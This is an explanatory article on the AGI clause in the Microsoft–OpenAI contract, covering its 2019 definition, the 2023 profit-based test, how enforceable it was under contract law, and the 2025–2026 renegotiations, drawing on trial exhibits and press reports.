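# The AGI clause and intellectual property terms in the Microsoft–OpenAI contract

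## The two companies, the licence and the sources for its terms

The AGI clause was a group of terms in the contract between Microsoft and OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. It said that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology would end or change once OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system better than people at most paid work. The companies agreed on the clause in 2019 and left OpenAI's board to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI. In October 2025 they added a requirement that an independent expert panel verify any such declaration. On 27 April 2026 they announced an amendment that removed most, and possibly all, of the clause.

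The doubt comes from how little the companies announced. OpenAI (2026) did not mention AGI in its April statement on the amendment. It described its payments to Microsoft as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and the software developer Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, took that phrase to mean that the clause was dead. The Verge, a technology news site, came to the same conclusion. That reading seems right for the payments. But the 2025 terms had also made Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods depend on AGI, and the statement does not mention that access, so outsiders cannot be sure that the whole clause is gone.

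These terms matter for AI safety because a laboratory that has sold rights to its technology may no longer be free to withhold a dangerous model or slow down.

### A nonprofit that needed computing power

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, with Sam Altman, now its chief executive, and Elon Musk as co-chairs. Its articles of incorporation give its purpose as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. In April 2018 it published a Charter, a short statement of principles, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition works as a description of an ambition but much less well as the trigger for a commercial contract, because the Charter gives no way to measure "most" or "outperform". Willison points out that two companies need something more concrete if their agreement depends on knowing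 when AGI has arrived.

The contract exists because donations could not pay for the computers OpenAI needed. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, documented the shortfall using emails and slide decks from court filings. In 2016 OpenAI was running its research on Amazon's cloud under a deal that gave it $50 million of computing for $10 million. A year later it asked Microsoft for 10,000 servers with Nvidia's latest chips, to train a system to play the video game Dota 2. A Microsoft executive told Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, that the cost made the idea a "non-starter", and OpenAI went to Google instead. Many rival laboratories belonged to companies with large cloud businesses and so did not pay market rates for server time (Fortune, 2019). Musk, the biggest early donor, cut back his commitment in early 2018. That December he told Altman by email that even several hundred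 million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed billions a year.

In March 2019 OpenAI therefore set up a for-profit company, OpenAI LP, underneath the nonprofit. It could take investors' money but capped their returns. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, told colleagues that the cap was larger than 90 percent of public companies and doubted that it constrained anybody much. TechYes' *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman*, a copy of a running list by The Verge, includes a term sheet that Altman sent to Musk in August 2018. The term sheet put the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit and specified that the nonprofit's directors owed duties only to the nonprofit, not to the investors. A board on those terms could, in principle, make a decision that cost its investors a lot of money, such as declaring AGI.

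Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019. In the announcement, OpenAI (2019) said that increasingly powerful AI needed a lot of capital for computing power. It wrote that building a product was the obvious way to cover the cost, but that doing so would have changed the laboratory's focus. OpenAI would instead license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Microsoft also became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, so part of what OpenAI spent on computing would go back to its investor.

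The announcement does not explain why the licence was to stop at AGI, but the reason can be inferred. The nonprofit existed to share AGI, and giving Microsoft commercial rights to it would have meant selling it instead. Altman made a similar argument in a text message to Musk in October 2022, defending the capped-profit structure as the only way he saw to raise enough capital and still be able to "give the AGI to humanity". The "pre-AGI" limit let OpenAI sell rights to its earlier technology to fund the development of AGI. The announcement also described AGI differently from the Charter, as a system that masters a field to world-expert level and masters more fields than any one person could, so a system might meet one definition well before the other.

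### What a licence gives, and what it does not

A technology licence lets someone use intellectual property (IP) for stated purposes and a stated time, while the owner keeps ownership. The IP might be the code that runs a model or the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. In an exclusive licence, the owner also promises not to grant the same rights to anyone else, while a non-exclusive licence leaves the owner free to do so. Exclusivity therefore stops OpenAI from granting the same rights to Microsoft's competitors, but it does not by itself widen what Microsoft may do with a model.

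Microsoft licensed OpenAI's language model GPT-3 exclusively in September 2020. Musk complained publicly that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI. Altman replied to him privately that Microsoft had received a copy of GPT-3 to use in its own products, and that OpenAI remained free to release its work itself. Although the licence was exclusive, OpenAI would continue to offer access to the model through an API, which lets other companies' software call it.

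Shares give their holder a claim on a company's value, and a board seat gives a vote on what the company does. Neither includes a right to use the company's models, and a shareholder that loses its licence keeps its shares. Microsoft has had the licence and an economic stake in OpenAI, but no voting seat on its board. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft corporate development executive, testified that Microsoft had "zero voting rights" at OpenAI.

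Microsoft had more power than this suggests. According to an internal OpenAI memo of June 2019, the investment came with approval rights over "Major Decisions", including changes to the company's structure, mergers and dissolution. Approval required a majority of the investors, weighted by how much each had invested, and Microsoft had invested 85 percent of the total. In 2025, OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to restructure, and a financing round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on its doing so by the end of the year. The companies rewrote the AGI clause in the same negotiations, and the veto probably helped Microsoft there.

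Microsoft also had informal influence over who sat on OpenAI's board, the body that would have declared AGI. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023 without consulting Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Within days, Nadella and two other senior Microsoft executives were discussing candidates for a new board with Altman by text message and rejecting some of them.

### From 2019 to 2026

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, up to $2 billion in March 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023. It did not disclose the 2021 investment until January 2023. By 31 March 2026 it had paid $11.8 billion of the $13 billion it had committed, according to om.co's *What Microsoft's 10-Q Says About OpenAI* (2026), which takes the figures from Microsoft's quarterly report. On 28 October 2025 the companies announced a new agreement alongside OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI (2025) put Microsoft's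 stake after the restructuring at roughly 27 percent, worth about $135 billion. The April 2026 amendment made Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products, which runs through 2032, non-exclusive.

The restructuring turned the for-profit arm into OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, or a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and holds about 26 percent. Reporters disagree on whether the foundation still controls the company. Fortune (2025) wrote that it does, and OpenAI's lawyer told a jury the same in May 2026, but GeekWire called the foundation a minority shareholder in a company it had "once controlled". These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a minority owner can control a company if it has the right to appoint the directors. GeekWire's figure measures ownership, but a decision to withhold a model depends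 on the power to appoint directors.

### How far to trust the sources

The contract is the best evidence for any of its terms, and the 2019 agreement is public. The 36-page document came out in May 2026 as a trial exhibit, according to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, another copy of a post by The Verge. The agreement's definition of AGI repeats the Charter's almost word for word. It settles questions about the original clause that reporters had been guessing at for years, but it is a poor guide to the current terms because the companies have changed them several times since.

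In the trial, *Musk v. Altman*, Musk accused OpenAI, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, of abandoning OpenAI's original nonprofit structure. He also accused Microsoft of helping them to breach a charitable trust, Quartz reported. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports that an advisory jury in Oakland found on 18 May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, that the judge adopted the verdict and dismissed the claims, and that Musk plans to appeal.

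The case was decided on timing, so the verdict does not settle what the Microsoft contract means. The case did make documents and testimony public, but these need to be read with some care. GeekWire, which went through more than 200 documents before the trial, cautioned that the latest batch was a partial record, selected to support Musk's case. An email from such a batch is good evidence that somebody wrote it, but weaker evidence of the final position, because a later message that changed that position may never have become an exhibit.

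Sworn testimony carries some weight because witnesses risk perjury charges, but these witnesses were hardly neutral. The most useful statement on withholding a model is Altman's, that Microsoft may commercialise only what OpenAI itself commercialises, alone or with other partners. He said this in answer to Microsoft's own lawyer, when both companies were defendants and wanted to rebut the charge that Microsoft was taking over OpenAI's technology. The statement may still be true, but it is an interested party's summary of a contract and deserves more weight where a document supports it. Wetter's testimony has that kind of support. He confirmed that Microsoft's approval rights covered the 2025 restructuring, and the 2019 memo lists changes of structure among the decisions that needed approval.

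The main sources for everything since October 2025 are the companies' joint statements. Microsoft (2025) posted the same text as OpenAI on the same day, then attached it to a stock-market filing, where a misleading claim could bring legal trouble. The companies' wording matched again in April 2026. Since both parties published the same account of the contract, there is little reason to doubt the terms they list, but the statements leave out a lot of detail. The 2025 statement extends Microsoft's rights to models built after AGI "with appropriate safety guardrails" but does not describe the guardrails. It also limits the size of certain models that Microsoft may build with OpenAI's IP, using compute thresholds that it does not specify. The 2026 statement puts a cap on OpenAI's payments without giving a figure. PitchBook (2026), a financial data firm, uses a cap of $38 billion.

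Press reports fill some of these gaps, with varying reliability. In December 2024 The Information, a technology news outlet, described a profit test for AGI in a then-undisclosed 2023 agreement. It relied on documents that OpenAI had distributed to investors, which are strong sourcing for a report on a secret contract. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* relates that an unnamed source also told The Information that Microsoft would get access to any technology OpenAI developed by 2030. Readers cannot check that claim, and the 2025 agreement superseded it by setting new dates.

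Neither company has published the October 2025 agreement or the April 2026 amendment in full. Microsoft's licence to models and products runs past 2030, but PitchBook's analysts noted in mid-2026 that the terms after that year were undisclosed.

A stock-market listing could change this, because US rules generally require a company that lists its shares to file its most important contracts as exhibits, though it may black out sensitive passages. In *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026), dated 8 June, OpenAI announced that it had sent a draft registration statement to the US securities regulator and had not decided when to go public. Fox Business' *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* explained that a confidential filing lets a company begin that process without immediately showing the public its detailed finances. Brockman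 has since said that he expects OpenAI to be ready to list in 2027, according to Kitson's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (2026). As of early December 2026, no prospectus is public.

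## How the original clause ended Microsoft's rights

The 2019 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", as TechYes quotes it from the trial exhibit. The terms based on this definition were brief and left much unspecified, including how Microsoft could contest a decision by OpenAI's board and exactly what Microsoft would lose.

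### Who decided, and how

OpenAI explained the mechanism on a web page about its corporate structure, which Fanatical Futurist (2023) quoted. The nonprofit's board, which then had six members, would determine when OpenAI had "attained AGI". An AGI system would be "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft". The page is OpenAI's own summary, but it defines AGI exactly as the contract does, which is some reason to trust the rest.

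Fortune (2025) reported that, until the October 2025 agreement, OpenAI alone could decide whether it had achieved AGI. Microsoft had no vote, and nobody outside OpenAI had to confirm the decision. The directors owed their duties to the nonprofit, and the for-profit arm was "legally bound to pursue" the nonprofit's mission, so the directors were not supposed to give much weight to Microsoft's losses.

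On the page, OpenAI did not list any tests, explain how sure the board had to be, or mention a notice period for Microsoft or a procedure for disputes. Landymore, relaying 2025 Wall Street Journal reporting in *Nonsensical Benchmark Hacking*, writes that Microsoft worried OpenAI might declare AGI in bad faith. Microsoft could sue if that happened, but the case might drag on. This suggests but doesn't prove that the contract offered no quicker way to settle the matter.

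OpenAI could also reach AGI without its board deciding that it had. If the board never took up the question, Microsoft could presumably go on using a system that met the definition. Musk had a similar worry in May 2023, when he was arranging for his lawyer to inspect documents on OpenAI's structure. In a text message on the exhibit list that TechYes copied, he wrote that he was concerned Microsoft would have "de facto control over AGI".

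### What Microsoft would have lost

Reporters have described Microsoft's loss in different ways. Landymore writes that the partnership would end and Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's future products. The Information describes a power to cut off access that would otherwise have run through 2030. According to a 2026 Reuters commentary, *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, the exclusive rights would revert to OpenAI.

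OpenAI's structure page suggests a narrower loss than the last two descriptions do. It said that Microsoft's licences "only apply to pre-AGI technology", which implies that Microsoft would have kept its rights to that technology after a declaration of AGI. For example, nothing in this wording required Microsoft to return its copy of GPT-3.

The meaning of "pre-AGI" is harder to settle. It could refer to a date, so that the licence covers whatever OpenAI made before the declaration, or to a level of ability, so that the licence covers whatever falls short of AGI, whenever OpenAI made it. Suppose the board declared AGI in March and OpenAI released a small model for answering customers' emails in June. Microsoft would have no rights to the new model under the first reading, but could use it under the second, because a program for answering emails is not AGI. Landymore's "future products" fits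 the first reading, but the structure page excluded only "such a system", which fits the second a little better. The difference could have been worth a lot of money, since many of the models a software company sells are modest ones.

The "other commercial terms" are less clear. Ithildin's *Musk v Altman 4:24-cv-04722*, an unsigned dossier that cites a court order of January 2026, calls the contracts Joint Development and Collaboration Agreements. It lists exclusive cloud computing, commercialisation of OpenAI's IP and building supercomputers among Microsoft's rights under them. If the dossier is right, the exclusion probably also let OpenAI run an AGI system on another company's cloud, though this is an inference from a second-hand summary of the contracts.

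The exclusion on OpenAI's page covered licences and commercial terms but did not mention ownership. Microsoft would have lost the use of the technology but kept a capped claim on the profits of the company that owned it. According to Ithildin, Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019 entitled it to a return of up to $20 billion.

### Testing the definition on a coding system

OpenAI executives discussed declaring AGI by releasing an AI coding agent better than an advanced human programmer, according to the Journal's sources, as cited in Landymore. Suppose OpenAI has such an agent, which turns a written description of a program into better software than professionals produce. It can't run a business unaided, because it is bad at choosing what to build, finding customers and dealing with a supplier who breaks an agreement. Is it AGI under the 2019 contract?

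The first difficulty is the word "system", which is singular in the contract and plural in the Charter. Under the Charter's wording, OpenAI could argue that separate systems for coding, law and design together outperform humans at most work. The contract seems to require one system that can do all of this work. This might not be much of an obstacle in practice, since OpenAI could put all three behind a single interface and call the result a system.

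The agent can work alone for a long time on a task someone gives it, so it is "highly autonomous" if that is all the term requires. But a person still has to decide which tasks are worth doing, so the agent doesn't qualify if autonomy includes setting and pursuing goals over months, which is roughly what running a business takes. The word "highly" doesn't settle the question because it has no threshold.

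"Outperforms humans" doesn't specify which humans. It could mean the average adult, the average professional or the best people in the field. The coding agent outperforms the first two, and maybe all three, but only at software. Reuters' commentary also raises the question of whether anyone can measure a system's performance at real work before deploying it, or when legal or ethical concerns have slowed its use. To be careful, OpenAI might need to know whether a system is AGI before releasing it widely, but the evidence might come only from that release.

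The agent falls furthest short on "most economically valuable work". Programming is a small part of what people are paid to do, so on an ordinary reading the agent isn't close. The best counterargument is that the agent could write software to do other jobs. If it could write a program to replace any bookkeeper, it might count as doing the bookkeeping too. But this argument works only if such programs cover most work, and the agent's failure at business suggests that they leave out large areas such as management and sales.

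The economic value of many jobs is also hard to define, as Reuters' commentary points out. The obvious measure is what people pay for the work, but AI changes that price. Suppose all paid work is worth 100 units, and a system meets the definition because it outperforms humans at work worth 60 of them. If OpenAI then releases the system and the price of that work falls by 90 percent, the 60 units are worth 6, while the rest are still worth 40. The system now outperforms humans at 6 units out of 46, or 13 percent, so it no longer meets the definition, although it is just as capable as before. (This ignores the extra demand that lower prices would create, which might make up some of the difference.) So the board would also have needed to choose a date for the prices, which the definition does not specify.

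The coding agent therefore probably isn't AGI under the contract, mainly because of the word "most" in the definition. Although the definition is vague, it excludes some systems fairly clearly, and it would presumably include a system that could do nearly any job better than nearly anyone. The board's judgment matters for the wide range of systems in between.

### Why both companies agreed to it

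OpenAI wanted the clause partly because it wished to share AGI instead of selling it, and partly to keep control of it. When the companies announced the deal in July 2019, Altman said it was "crucial that AGI is deployed safely and securely", as Fortune (2019) reported. Brockman wrote in OpenAI's announcement that technical success would not be enough, and that society also had to be well prepared for AGI. OpenAI could hardly have promised this if Microsoft had held a right to put AGI into its own products.

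OpenAI's founders had argued about control before. In September 2017 Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, told Musk in an email that his proposed structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They wrote that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship" and that creating a structure that allowed one would be a bad idea. Their concern was about Musk, but it also applies to a corporate partner. In October 2020 Altman told Musk that Microsoft still seemed the best source of money "with the least compromise", and the AGI clause was one of the terms that limited that compromise.

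Accounts differ on why Microsoft accepted the clause. The Information reported that Microsoft executives had few reservations about it in 2019, because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. According to the Journal's sources, some executives never wanted the clause, and Microsoft accepted it because it was so far behind on AI. Both accounts could be true of different people. But the Journal's dates from a time when Microsoft was trying to get rid of the clause, and executives may have remembered their doubts as stronger than they were. Either way, Microsoft was giving up something it thought it would probably never need in return for technology it wanted immediately, which looks like a reasonable trade given what people believed in 2019.

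By 2022, the clause that could end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's later systems was a much bigger risk than it had been three years earlier, because Microsoft had come to depend on OpenAI. That April, as Microsoft prepared to invest another $10 billion, Nadella wrote in an internal email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. He was referring to IBM's reliance on Microsoft in the early years of the personal computer. He later testified that Microsoft was "outsourcing essentially a lot of the core IP development" to OpenAI and that he had wanted to make sure Microsoft had access to the results, GeekWire reported. He called the investment a "one-way door", because Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself.

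### Was the clause "arbitrary and unenforceable"?

Some Microsoft executives complained that a court could not enforce the clause at all and that OpenAI could use it whenever it liked, according to the Journal's sources.

A court can refuse to enforce a term that is too vague for anyone to tell whether a party has complied. The definition of AGI might have failed on that ground if a judge had to apply it, but the contract gave that decision to OpenAI's board. A judge can determine whether the board made a decision without deciding what AGI is. Companies often handle vague standards this way, and courts generally try to uphold such terms when both sides clearly meant them to have effect.

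If a court struck out the clause, Microsoft would want the licence to continue without any limit at AGI. OpenAI would reply that it had never agreed to license AGI and that the limit was a central part of the bargain. A judge would have good reason to hesitate before giving Microsoft a right that the companies had deliberately left out.

The complaint about arbitrariness is stronger, but contract law partly addresses it. Press coverage of the 2019 agreement does not identify its governing law, but courts in California, New York and Delaware, three likely candidates, all read a duty of good faith into contracts. When a contract leaves a decision to one party, this duty usually requires that party to decide honestly and not on a whim. Without a limit like this, OpenAI's promise to license its technology would have been close to worthless, because OpenAI could have escaped it at any time by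 announcing AGI.

*Dalton v. Educational Testing Service*, which New York's highest court decided in 1995, shows how this works. A testing company had reserved the right to cancel any score it believed there was reason to question. A student's score on the SAT, a college entrance exam, rose by 410 points, and the company suspected that someone else had taken the test for him. The court found that the company had broken the contract by failing to consider the evidence the student sent in. It required the company to consider that evidence in good faith, but did not rule on whether the score was genuine or require the company to release it.

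A court might have handled a challenge to a declaration of AGI in much the same way. It would have asked what evidence the board looked at and whether the directors believed what they declared, but it would have avoided deciding for itself whether the system was AGI. A declaration made during a dispute over money would have looked like an attempt by OpenAI to take back rights it had sold. OpenAI would also have had to hand over its internal messages, and if the directors had written about the declaration as a bargaining tool, Microsoft would have had a good case.

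The extent of the duty would have depended on how the agreement worded the board's power. In *Carma Developers v. Marathon Development California* (1992), a landlord ended a lease when the tenant asked to sublet, so that the landlord could take the benefit of higher rents. California's Supreme Court upheld this because the lease expressly permitted it. If the 2019 agreement gave OpenAI's board "sole discretion", or something like it, Microsoft would have found it harder to challenge the board's decision.

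A court would also have had to choose a standard for judging the board's decision. When a contract depends on one side being satisfied, US courts tend to ask what a reasonable person would conclude about commercial quality or mechanical performance, but require only honesty on matters of taste or personal judgment. AGI has features of both, and the choice of standard could decide the coding agent case. A reasonable board would struggle to find that an agent that only writes software outperforms humans at most work. But a board might sincerely believe this, perhaps because its members expected software to take over everything else, and that could be enough under the honesty standard.

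So "unenforceable" seems too strong. OpenAI could probably have enforced the clause for a system that most experts accepted as AGI, and would have been in trouble if it had used the clause on a thin pretext. The executives were right that the clause was badly suited to such a valuable contract. Reuters' commentary compares it with catastrophe bonds, which pay out after disasters such as hurricanes. Vague terms in one such deal led to a five-year legal fight after a hurricane in 2008, and issuers have since moved towards triggers that anyone can check, such as wind speed at a particular place. In biotech mergers, payments often depend on whether the US drug regulator approves a treatment by a certain date.

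AGI has no obvious equivalent of a wind gauge, whose reading neither party to a contract can influence. A benchmark score is easy to check, but a laboratory can train a model to do well on the benchmark. A drug regulator is a better precedent, because it is an outside body whose decision neither company controls. The 2019 contract had no such body, and Microsoft and OpenAI did not add one until 2025.

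Even a good legal case might not have helped Microsoft much. Microsoft would have gone without OpenAI's newest system during the lawsuit, and a judgment two or three years later would have come too late to have much commercial value. OpenAI would have faced risks too, since it relied on Microsoft for its computers. Each company could have done the other a lot of harm before a judge ruled, so both had a reason to negotiate.

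### What the clause did not require

The clause ended a licence but did not require OpenAI to stop training, delay a release or keep a system from the public. After declaring AGI, OpenAI could have sold the system to anyone, including Microsoft on new terms. A declaration would even have given OpenAI more commercial reason to release the system, because it would no longer have had to share the rights.

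OpenAI's founders had considered limiting the release of dangerous technology. In October 2015 Altman suggested to Musk a Safety Board that would act as a "second key" for releasing anything that could be dangerous. A month later he proposed a bylaw requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity, and suggested mentioning the rule in researchers' employment contracts. The AGI clause instead had OpenAI's board judge whether a system was better than people at most paid work, not whether it was dangerous.

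Those questions can have different answers. A model might help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks long before it could do most people's jobs. Such a model would still be pre-AGI technology covered by Microsoft's licence, so the AGI clause gave OpenAI no grounds for keeping it from Microsoft.

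## The profit test of 2023 and the dispute over declaring AGI

When Microsoft agreed to invest another $10 billion in OpenAI in January 2023, the companies added a second test for AGI to their contract. A system would count as "sufficient AGI" if it could generate the maximum profit that OpenAI owed its early investors. OpenAI had capped its investors' returns, so the size of the caps determined how hard the test was to meet.

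### How much the investors could earn

Unlike an ordinary company, OpenAI's for-profit arm capped how much each investor could gain. This cap was called the target redemption amount. Once every investor had reached their cap, any further profits, known as the residual, would go to the nonprofit.

Some early investors had very high ceilings. The University of Michigan invested $20 million and could receive up to $2 billion, 100 times its money, according to Ground News' *Michigan’s $20 Million OpenAI Bet Becomes A $2 Billion Jackpot*. Microsoft accepted lower multiples. The judge in *Musk v. Altman* set them out in a January 2026 order, reproduced in FindLaw's *Musk v. Altman*:

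| Date of Microsoft's investment | Amount | Maximum return | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion | 6 |
| Total | $13 billion | $92 billion | about 7 |

The $92 billion total made headlines in May 2026, when Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, questioned Nadella about a memo that Microsoft's board had received in January 2023. The three ceilings add up to exactly $92 billion, so the total was the most Microsoft could receive at that point and not necessarily what it expected. Bloomberg Law's headline, *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026), makes the figure sound like a goal, and GeekWire called it a projection. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reported that Nadella told Molo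 he could just as well write down "zero" or "negative".

The other well-known figure, about $100 billion, comes from The Information's report of December 2024 and covers OpenAI's "earliest investors", including Microsoft. The simplest way to reconcile the two figures is that Microsoft's $92 billion was most of the $100 billion, and the other early investors' ceilings made up the rest. A rough calculation supports this. Microsoft's first $1 billion was 85 percent of the capital in the for-profit arm, so the other investors had put in about $176 million. If they all had Michigan's multiple of 100, they could receive about $18 billion between them, bringing the total to $110 billion, which is reasonably close to the reported figure.

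David Schizer, a tax law expert who testified for Musk, calculated a much larger figure: OpenAI would have to make $275 billion to pay every investor in full under the 2023 agreement. This probably includes people who invested later, so it is not the same as the threshold in the profit test. The nonprofit's ceiling was $6.08 billion, or about 2 percent of the $275 billion, although the nonprofit would also get the residual.

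Microsoft's ceiling was also due to rise by 20 percent a year from January 2025. The judge's order applies the increase only to the $60 billion from the 2023 investment, which would have brought Microsoft's total to about $118 billion by January 2026. Molo applied it to the whole $92 billion, for a total of about $132 billion. The order is probably the better guide, because it describes each investment separately. Either way, as Schizer pointed out, the increases would reduce what was left for the nonprofit.

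The ceilings applied only to Microsoft's return on its investment. OpenAI also paid Microsoft for cloud computing, as Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v Altman day 9 Microsoft OpenAI witnesses defend evolving partnership* (2026) noted. Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, told colleagues in 2019 that if OpenAI succeeded, the real money would come from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business.

### Able to earn the profit, without having earned it

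According to The Information, as quoted by Willison, the test required systems with the "ability to generate" the maximum profits, so OpenAI did not have to earn the money first.

In principle, OpenAI could have met the test while it was still losing money, because a system might be able to earn $100 billion well before OpenAI collected it. Some coverage blurred this distinction between potential and collected profit. The Decoder noted that OpenAI was making a loss and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, and concluded that reaching $100 billion could take many years, which is a fair conclusion about collected profit.

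Somebody would have to estimate what the system could earn, and Microsoft had to approve the method. This was weaker than a right to approve the estimate itself, because Microsoft could not agree to a method and then reject the result just because it disliked the number. However, a profit forecast depends on so many assumptions that the choice of method could easily decide the result.

Neither company has publicly explained why they tied AGI to the investors' returns. One plausible reason is that if a system could earn enough to pay the investors everything OpenAI owed them, OpenAI could argue that ending the licence would not deprive them of any promised return. But a system's ability to earn that money does not guarantee that investors will receive it. Microsoft would also lose the chance to put the system into its own products, and the ceilings on investors' returns did not limit sales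 of those products.

### A model that has earned $5 billion

Suppose an OpenAI model has made $5 billion in profit so far, and OpenAI forecasts another $12 billion a year for ten years, or $120 billion. If the test counted only past profit, the model would be 5 percent of the way to a $100 billion threshold. Because the test is based on the ability to make profit, OpenAI can claim that the model has already passed.

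Microsoft could accept OpenAI's sales forecast and still disagree about the profit. For example, OpenAI might have subtracted the cost of running the model but not the $30 billion it spent developing it. Subtracting that too would leave $90 billion, and the model would fail the profit test. OpenAI could reply that it has already spent the development money, so that cost doesn't affect what the model can generate in profit from now on.

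They could also disagree about the period. OpenAI replaces its models often, so Microsoft might say that ten years is far too long and allow only five, which gives $60 billion. Even over ten years, the total is lower once later payments are discounted to today's value. At 10 percent a year, a fairly ordinary discount rate for a business, ten annual payments of $12 billion are worth about $74 billion now. OpenAI's best response is that the test concerned what the model could earn, so its decision to replace the model early should not count against it.

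The $120 billion might be the average of two equally likely outcomes: $200 billion if the model stays ahead of its rivals, and $40 billion if a competitor matches it and prices fall. The average is above the $100 billion threshold, but the model has only an even chance of reaching the threshold. It is unclear from the published wording whether an even chance counts as an "ability to generate" $100 billion.

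It is also hard to tell how much of the profit comes from the model itself. Customers may choose ChatGPT because they already know it, or because their employer has a contract with OpenAI. If OpenAI would have made $50 billion over the same period with its previous model, Microsoft could argue that the new one adds only $70 billion.

Finally, the threshold may have changed over time, though press accounts of the contract don't make clear whether it was fixed. If it rose with Microsoft's ceiling, Microsoft's part alone would have been about $118 billion by January 2026, based on the judge's account of the increase, and the other early investors' returns would have taken the total above $120 billion.

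Reasonable people could defend either side of most of these disagreements, so Microsoft's right to approve the method would have worked much like a veto. Refusing to approve any method might have breached its duty of good faith, but Microsoft would have had little need to do so, because it could have insisted on cautious accounting.

### Whether the board could still act alone

A system could meet the profit test without meeting the Charter's definition of AGI, or the reverse. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made about $100 billion in profit in 2024, mostly from advertising, but its search engine can't do most people's jobs. Conversely, a system might outperform humans at most work but make little money because several rivals sell something just as good.

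Who decided whether AGI had been reached mattered more in the negotiations. OpenAI's board could apply the Charter definition by itself, but the profit test needed Microsoft's cooperation. OpenAI's bargaining power in 2025 therefore depended on whether the 2023 test had replaced the board's power or been added alongside it. Accounts conflict about which happened.

The Information wrote that OpenAI would achieve AGI "only when" its systems could generate the profits, which sounds like a replacement. Molo also told the court that the 2023 agreement had extended Microsoft's access to include AGI, according to Luciano-Adams. The test's name, "Sufficient AGI", gives this some support because it implies that OpenAI could build an AGI that was not sufficient, and Microsoft might have kept its rights to that AGI.

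However, a source told Wired in June 2025 that the contract contained both tests and that the board could still declare AGI under the Charter's definition without Microsoft's agreement. OpenAI's web page on its structure, as quoted in 2023, also left the decision to the board and did not mention profits. GeekWire wrote that, until the October 2025 agreement, a declaration by the board would have cut Microsoft off from future models.

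OpenAI's board probably kept its separate power to declare AGI. Perhaps the best evidence is that Microsoft pushed hard in 2025 to remove the AGI clause, which it would have had much less reason to do if OpenAI could not act without its approval. However, only the text of the 2023 contract could rule out Molo's version.

### The negotiations of 2025

OpenAI announced in December 2024 that it would give up its capped-profit structure. The change, which OpenAI called "Watershed" internally, required Microsoft's consent, and Microsoft wanted access to OpenAI's technology even after AGI. In June 2025 the Financial Times reported that Microsoft was prepared to abandon the talks and rely on its existing contract, which ran until 2030. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed publicly accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behaviour and, according to the Journal's sources,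 declaring AGI on the basis of a coding agent.

In a February 2025 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Nadella had already called a company's claim to have reached AGI "nonsensical benchmark hacking". He said the real benchmark would be the world economy growing by 10 percent a year. It has recently grown by about 3 percent a year. At 10 percent, it would double in about seven years instead of roughly 23.

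Neither company could do much to manipulate economic growth, which is a clear advantage in a test, but the test would be very slow. Businesses can take years to reorganise around a new technology, and a shortage of electricity or a war could hold growth down however good the technology was. Microsoft might therefore have kept its rights for years to a system that already met the Charter's definition. Nadella was speaking in an interview, not proposing contract terms, so his remark is mainly useful as a sign that Microsoft would have responded to a declaration of AGI by asking why the economy looked so normal.

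OpenAI had its own difficulty defining AGI. In 2024 its researchers wrote a paper, "Five Levels of General AI Capabilities", which OpenAI did not publish. A version from that September, seen by Wired, placed many of OpenAI's models at the first level, roughly meaning that they were fluent in language and could do a wide range of tasks at least as well as a beginner. Some were approaching the second level, which included tasks that would take a trained expert about an hour. The researchers avoided choosing a single definition of AGI because they thought the term was too vague and too binary.

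Publishing the paper, which placed OpenAI's models at the first of five levels, could have made it awkward for the board to declare AGI a few months later. One of Wired's sources said that people at OpenAI had cited the Microsoft partnership as a reason not to publish, while another said that the paper had not met the company's technical standards. OpenAI denied that it had held the ideas back to protect the partnership.

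Both explanations could be true, but the paper's existence matters more than the motive. Keeping it private would have avoided public embarrassment but would have helped little in court, where Microsoft could have demanded a copy and asked the directors why they disagreed with their own researchers.

### Was the threat credible?

OpenAI's bargaining position was strong if its board could act alone, since a lawsuit would have been too slow to help Microsoft much. Microsoft also had a lot of business at stake. According to GeekWire, Wetter, the Microsoft corporate development executive, testified that the partnership had brought in about $9.5 billion of direct revenue by March 2025. The Information's broader count, which includes sales of Microsoft's own AI products, was more than $30 billion between 2023 and 2025.

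So much money was involved that Microsoft had reason to worry about a declaration even if it thought one unlikely. If OpenAI's later models were worth $100 billion to Microsoft, for example, a 5 percent chance of losing them would be an expected loss of $5 billion, and Microsoft could justify a large concession to avoid that risk.

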